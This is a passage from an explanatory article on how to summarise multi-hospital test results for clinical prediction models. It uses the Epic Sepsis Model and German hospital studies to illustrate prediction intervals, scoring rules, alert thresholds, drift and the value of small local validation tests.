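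A useful comparison of the summaries therefore needs many hospitals. With 100 hospitals, an interval's measured coverage would have a standard error of about two percentage points, which is small enough to tell 95% from 85%. Testing more models at the same eight hospitals would help less, because a hospital with unusual scanners may be difficult for every model. The 225 English general practices in the heart failure study would be a good first dataset, and the brain tumor challenge has 41 models at up to 32 institutions.

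The four intensive care databases show the same difficulty with real patients. Suppose the Swiss kidney injury result were hidden. The other three AUROCs average 0.832, the lowest is 0.804 and worst+gap is 0.752, all well above the Swiss result of 0.683. The prediction interval does contain it, but with three sources it runs from about 0.25 to 0.99. (This isn't a strict test, because the models behind the other three scores trained on Swiss patients.)

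### Matching the summary to the decision

Until someone runs a large contest on real hospitals, the choice of summary has to rest on what each one estimates.

| Decision | Most useful summary |
|---|---|
| Choose between two models or training methods | Mean difference over the same sites, with its confidence interval and each site's difference |
| Choose a training method when a shortcut may reverse at some sites | Worst-site score or worst+gap, alongside the average |
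| Estimate total errors across a health system's own patients | Pooled accuracy, weighted by expected patient numbers |
| Decide which of the tested hospitals should use a model | Each hospital's own score with its confidence interval |
| Decide whether a new, similar hospital should use a model | Prediction interval and the chance of falling below the minimum |
| Set a standard for a product used at a hundred or more hospitals | Tenth-percentile score, or the share of hospitals below the minimum |
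| Plan for local recalibration | Prediction interval for the ratio of observed to expected cases |

For a new hospital, the chance that the model falls below the minimum is the easiest of these summaries to act on, because the hospital can weigh it against the harm a failure would do. If a failing model would do five times as much harm as a working one does good, the hospital breaks even when the chance of failure is one in six, or about 17%. The invented model's chance is 13%, so buying the model makes sense if the hospital trusts that estimate. But the results from the eight hospitals are compatible with anything from about 2% to 27%, so the estimate alone can't justify the decision.

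A small local test would help more than a better summary. Suppose the ninth hospital tried the model on 100 of its own patients. If the model was right about 88 of them, combining that result with those from the other eight hospitals would lower the chance of failure from 13% to about 1%. If it was right about only 78, the chance would rise to about 45%, and the hospital should test more patients or reject the model.

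## When the next hospital is unlike those already tested

Every summary of past results, from the site average to the prediction interval, relies on exchangeability or something close to it. This assumption holds if nothing known about the new hospital suggests that its score will be better or worse than those at the tested hospitals. Choosing the test hospitals at random from all those that might use the model would justify the assumption. In practice, hospitals usually take part because they have researchers, good records and an interest in the model. Calculations on the old scores can't show how the next hospital differs. In the invented example, no summary of the other seven hospitals predicted the failure at Hospital H.

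### Which hospitals run the tests

Wong and colleagues report that 731 hospitals were using the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model by August 2025. The four health systems in their study contributed nine hospitals, about 1% of that number, and two of the nine are large academic centers that were each a site by themselves. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) found 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, most from university hospitals and their partners, so a small rural hospital will find few results from places like itself.

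Results from academic centers can overstate or understate how well a model will perform at other hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centers in seven countries, where AUROCs were 0.90 to 0.95 at specialist cancer centers and 0.85 to 0.93 elsewhere. The sepsis model showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.82 and 0.85 at the two academic centers and 0.90 and 0.92 at the two systems that include community or safety-net hospitals. A buyer therefore can't correct for the choice of test sites by subtracting a fixed amount from the average.

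Publication adds another bias. Some journals want papers that introduce a model to include an external test, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that this may encourage developers to report a single setting where the model performed well.

Benchmarks can also be biased the other way, as WILDS is, because it keeps only datasets with a clear drop in performance. The intensive care review by Rockenschaub and colleagues suggests how much such a rule could inflate the average drop. Across all the external tests in the review, AUROC fell by an average of 0.037. Keeping only the tests where it fell by more than 0.05 would discard three-fifths of them, including every improvement, and raise the average drop above 0.05.

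### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It had developed the model with data from three health care organizations and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all patients. It caught sepsis that doctors had not treated promptly in only 7% of the patients who had it.

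A larger study by Lyons and colleagues in 2023 found low scores elsewhere too, suggesting that Michigan was not an exception. It covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals in one network. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's figures from Lyons's team.

| Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 12.1% | 0.56 |
| 12.0% | 0.54 |
| 8.2% | 0.70 |
| 7.7% | 0.69 |
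| 7.2% | 0.69 |
| 6.5% | 0.60 |
| 5.2% | 0.66 |
| 4.8% | 0.72 |
| 4.0% | 0.72 |

Every hospital's result fell below Epic's range. The random-effects formulas give a tau of 0.30 on the logit scale and a prediction interval of 0.47 to 0.80.

The gap between Epic's figures and these could come from how the model was scored rather than from the hospitals. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) scored the first version in three ways on the same Michigan patients. Its AUROC was 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, including those made after a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before that point. But in 85% of stays with sepsis, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers also excluded predictions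 made after those orders, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The scoring rule changed the result by 0.40, more than twice the range across the nine hospitals. Past scores are therefore a guide to the next hospital only if everyone scores the model in the same way.

Outside results are sometimes close to a developer's figures, as they were for another Epic tool, the deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death. Epic's sites averaged 0.80, and Patel and colleagues' pooled estimate was 0.79. For Epic's end-of-life index, the figures were 0.89 and 0.76. Two of the three outside tests of that index covered only cancer patients, so the difference may partly reflect which patients were included.

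Epic released the second version in 2022. Unlike the first, it is built from many decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. At the four health systems, the first version scored 0.65 to 0.84, and the second did better at every site. The second version scored 0.80 to 0.90 on predictions made before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the test on which the first version had done no better than chance. But more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

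The first version scored 0.84 at one of these systems, above the prediction interval from the nine hospitals. A likely reason is that the patients differed. The four-system study included everyone evaluated in the emergency department, while the nine-hospital data came from inpatient admissions. At two of the four systems, the median visit lasted only about five hours, and people who go home that quickly are probably easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis.

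### When AUROC holds but the alerts fail

The Epic model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the second version needed a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, but its AUROC would have been the same, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients.

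Hospitals with similar AUROCs can also have very different false alarm rates. Michigan and Oregon had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.85, but when each used its own threshold, 13% of flagged patients had sepsis at Michigan, compared with 26% at Oregon. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar problem with a model that had an AUROC of 0.86. At the threshold the researchers chose, the model gave about six false alerts for every true one.

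Local routines also matter. The second version can't make a reliable prediction in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 54% of all cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. At a hospital with a slow laboratory, the model could have a good AUROC and still give no useful warning for many patients.

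### Changes over time

A hospital can also change over time. Sun (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, tested models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury in daily use at three German hospitals in the first half of 2021. Each hospital used models trained on its own past patients. The models performed almost as well in live use as on past patients, with an average AUROC of 0.942 compared with 0.948.

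Performance fell much more when the models were tested at a different hospital, with the average AUROC dropping to 0.863. The software had logged every prediction request, which made it possible to run the same patients through the other hospitals' models without installing them. The worst result came from a kidney injury model trained at a heart and diabetes center in Bad Oeynhausen, whose AUROC fell by 0.205 at a hospital in Stuttgart.

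One reason these scores are high is that they come from the day of discharge, when the patient's record is complete. At the end of the day of admission, when a warning would be more useful, the live average was 0.831. Dedalus, the company that makes the software, also employs most of the researchers.

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues followed two of the hospitals for longer in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They trained models on older records and tested them on each later year, which simulates several years of use. For sepsis in Nürtingen, AUROC was 0.963 in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021, and about 17 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis in each of those years. But the number of patients who triggered an alert rose from 119 to 172 per 1,000, so false alerts rose by roughly half.

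The researchers link the increase in alerts in Nürtingen, which began before the COVID-19 pandemic, to longer patient records, which gave the model more observations that could trigger an alert. In Bad Oeynhausen, the alert rate for sepsis stayed between 12% and 13%. The balance between the benefit of correct alerts and the harm of false ones did not change significantly at either hospital, though staff in Nürtingen would have had more alerts to deal with.

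Alert rates can change much faster than this. When COVID-19 reached the United States, daily sepsis alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Alerts per patient more than doubled. Hospitals had canceled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts were probably correct.

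Using a model can also change the results of later tests. Suppose 100 patients each have a 30% risk of some complication, the model predicts this correctly, and the treatment it prompts prevents a third of the cases. The hospital sees 20 complications instead of 30 and may conclude that the model overestimates risk. If it recalibrates the predictions to 20% and sends alerts only above 25%, these patients no longer trigger alerts and the complications return. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult problem. With sepsis, alerts can instead make a model look more accurate than it is. An alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study of the second Epic model used those orders to define suspected infection, so some alerts could have been counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. The researchers think the effect was small, because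 sepsis rates didn't change after the new model arrived.

### Using what is known about the new hospital

If analysts know why scores differ, they can forecast separately for different kinds of hospital. *Meta-regression* does this by replacing the single mean *μ* in the random-effects model with *μ* + *βx*, where *x* is a characteristic of the hospital and *β* is its effect. Tau-squared then measures only the variation that *x* doesn't explain.

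In the sepsis study by Lyons and colleagues, the first version of Epic's model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with multiple conditions and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One suggested explanation is that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

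Across the nine hospitals in the table, AUROC tends to be lower where sepsis is more common (correlation −0.80). Adding the sepsis rate to the random-effects model lowers tau from 0.30 to 0.19. The prediction interval for AUROC becomes 0.60 to 0.81 for a hospital where 4% of encounters involve sepsis, and 0.43 to 0.70 where 12% do. The first hospital might reasonably test the model further, while the second should probably look for a different model.

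However, most of this pattern comes from the two hospitals with sepsis rates near 12%, and without them the correlation is only −0.21. The adjustment also does poorly on the 2021 Michigan study, where the sepsis rate was 6.6%. It predicts an AUROC of 0.67, but the actual result was 0.63, which is closer to the nine hospitals' plain average of 0.65. The Michigan result alone is not enough to reject the adjustment, but nine hospitals are too few to rely on it. Analysts should choose which characteristic to adjust for before looking at the scores, because one of a dozen candidates will often fit nine hospitals well by chance.

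### Estimates from unlabeled local data

A new hospital usually has many patient records but few diagnoses that anyone has checked against the model's definition. Several methods estimate the model's accuracy without checked diagnoses.

The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy at a new hospital is to average its stated confidence across patients there. If it is 95% confident about 70 patients and 65% confident about another 30, its expected accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.65, or 0.86. This works if the model is well calibrated at the new hospital. Another method uses a confidence cutoff from the old hospitals. If the model was right about 87% of patients there, the analyst picks the cutoff that its confidence exceeded for 87% of those patients. If its confidence exceeds that cutoff for only 78% of the new hospital's patients, its estimated accuracy there is 0.78.

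Analysts can also train several models and measure how often they disagree, since some of them must be wrong when they do. Or they can reweight the earlier patients to match the new hospital's mix of ages and illnesses, then recalculate accuracy. Reweighting corrects for differences in case mix as long as similar patients have the same outcomes at both places.

All these methods rely on a link found at the old hospitals, either between confidence and correctness or between a patient's data and the diagnosis, and they mislead when that link changes. In 2011, an estimate of deaths after heart surgery based only on EuroSCORE's predictions would have been almost three times the actual number. Agreement between models also misleads if they all learned the same shortcut, because they will then make the same mistakes.

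A method that estimates a model's accuracy at a new hospital from the images alone can be wrong no matter how much data it has. Two hospitals could have identical sets of images but different diagnoses, for example because they define the disease differently. The method would have to give both hospitals the same estimate, even if the model's accuracy is 0.90 at one and 0.70 at the other.

Unlabeled data are more useful as a warning. A hospital can track its alert rate every day at almost no cost, and doing so would have revealed both the slow rise in Nürtingen and the jump during the pandemic. An unusual rate is a good reason to check some diagnoses, but a hospital can't conclude from a normal rate that the model works.

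### What a test on 200 local patients adds

Suppose the ninth hospital in the invented example tries the model on 200 of its own patients and it is right about 174 of them, an accuracy of 0.87. Before this test, the forecast on the logit scale had a mean of 1.944 and a variance of 0.210, which gave a prediction interval of 0.70 to 0.96. The local result has a logit of 1.901 and a sampling variance of 0.044. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

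(1.944/0.210 + 1.901/0.044) / (1/0.210 + 1/0.044) = 1.91

with a standard error of 1/√(1/0.210 + 1/0.044), or 0.19. Going 1.96 standard errors either side and converting back to accuracy gives an interval of 0.82 to 0.91, about a third as wide as before. (This treats the forecast as a bell curve, which makes little difference once there are local data.)

The table shows this result and two worse ones.

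| Correct out of 200 | 95% interval, local test alone | 95% interval, combined with the eight hospitals | Chance that true accuracy is below 0.80 (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 0.82 to 0.91 | 0.82 to 0.91 | Under 1% |
| 160 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.76 to 0.86 | 33% |
| 148 | 0.67 to 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.81 | 94% |

In the 174 case, the eight earlier hospitals supply only 17% of the weight, so the local test narrows the interval and makes exchangeability much less important. A hospital that thinks it is unlike those eight can ignore them and use the local interval, which is almost the same. With 148 correct, the earlier results make the model look slightly better than the local test does, so a hospital with unusual patients or equipment has reason to rely on its own figure.

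The 200 patients have to be typical of those who will get the model's predictions (consecutive admissions, for example). For a rare condition, 200 is too few. At the sepsis rates in the four health systems, 2.2% to 7.1%, a sample of 200 would contain 4 to 14 cases. Reaching the usual minimum of 100 cases would take about 1,400 to 4,500 patients.

A hospital can answer some questions with fewer records. To estimate what share of alerts are correct, it can review 100 patients who triggered one. If 20 of them have sepsis, the standard error is four percentage points. But this review doesn't show how many patients with sepsis the model missed. Estimating that takes a much larger sample of patients without alerts.

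### Repeated testing and its cost

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local test before a hospital starts using a model, and suggest monitoring and updating it afterwards. They argue that every model has an expiration date, though it usually goes unstated. Even good, consistent results at dozens of hospitals would not guarantee success at the next. The most recent evaluations of Epic's tools, by Wong and colleagues and by Patel and colleagues in 2026, also called for local validation before deployment. These recommendations do not bind hospitals, and Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them.

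Testing takes time because someone with clinical training has to read the records. At 15 minutes each, 200 records take 50 hours. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. In the earlier example, the model has a 13% chance of failing, and a failing model does five times as much harm as a working one does good. If a working model is worth one unit, buying without a test has an expected value of 0.87 − 0.65, or 0.22. A test that always identified a failing model would raise this to 0.87, because the hospital would then reject the model. Such a test is worth 0.65 units, about two-thirds of the value of a working model. A test on 200 records is worth somewhat less because it will sometimes give the wrong answer.

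For a large hospital, 50 hours of work is almost certainly a small burden by that standard. A hospital with a tenth as many patients gets about a tenth of the benefit, but reading 200 records takes just as long. With 2,000 admissions a year and a sepsis rate of 3.3%, it would also need 18 months to see 100 cases, and by then its patients or routines may have changed. Requiring every hospital to run a full test every year could therefore stop small hospitals from using models that would help them.

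Small hospitals can share the work of testing a model. The German study suggests one way to do this: a vendor or university could run the model on logged patient data from many hospitals without installing it at each. Staff would still have to check the diagnoses. If five similar hospitals each reviewed 40 patients, their combined accuracy would be about as precise as one hospital's result from 200. The standard error at each hospital would still be about 0.05, too large to rule out a failure at one of them. The shared test would mainly show whether the model does worse at small hospitals as a group than at the academic centers. It would also add five sites of the kind most lacking in published studies.

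Instead of repeating tests only on fixed dates, a hospital could watch its alert rate continuously and review records when the rate rises or falls, or when the hospital changes its laboratory, scanners or record software. It would still need an occasional scheduled check, because a model can start making more mistakes without sending more alerts.
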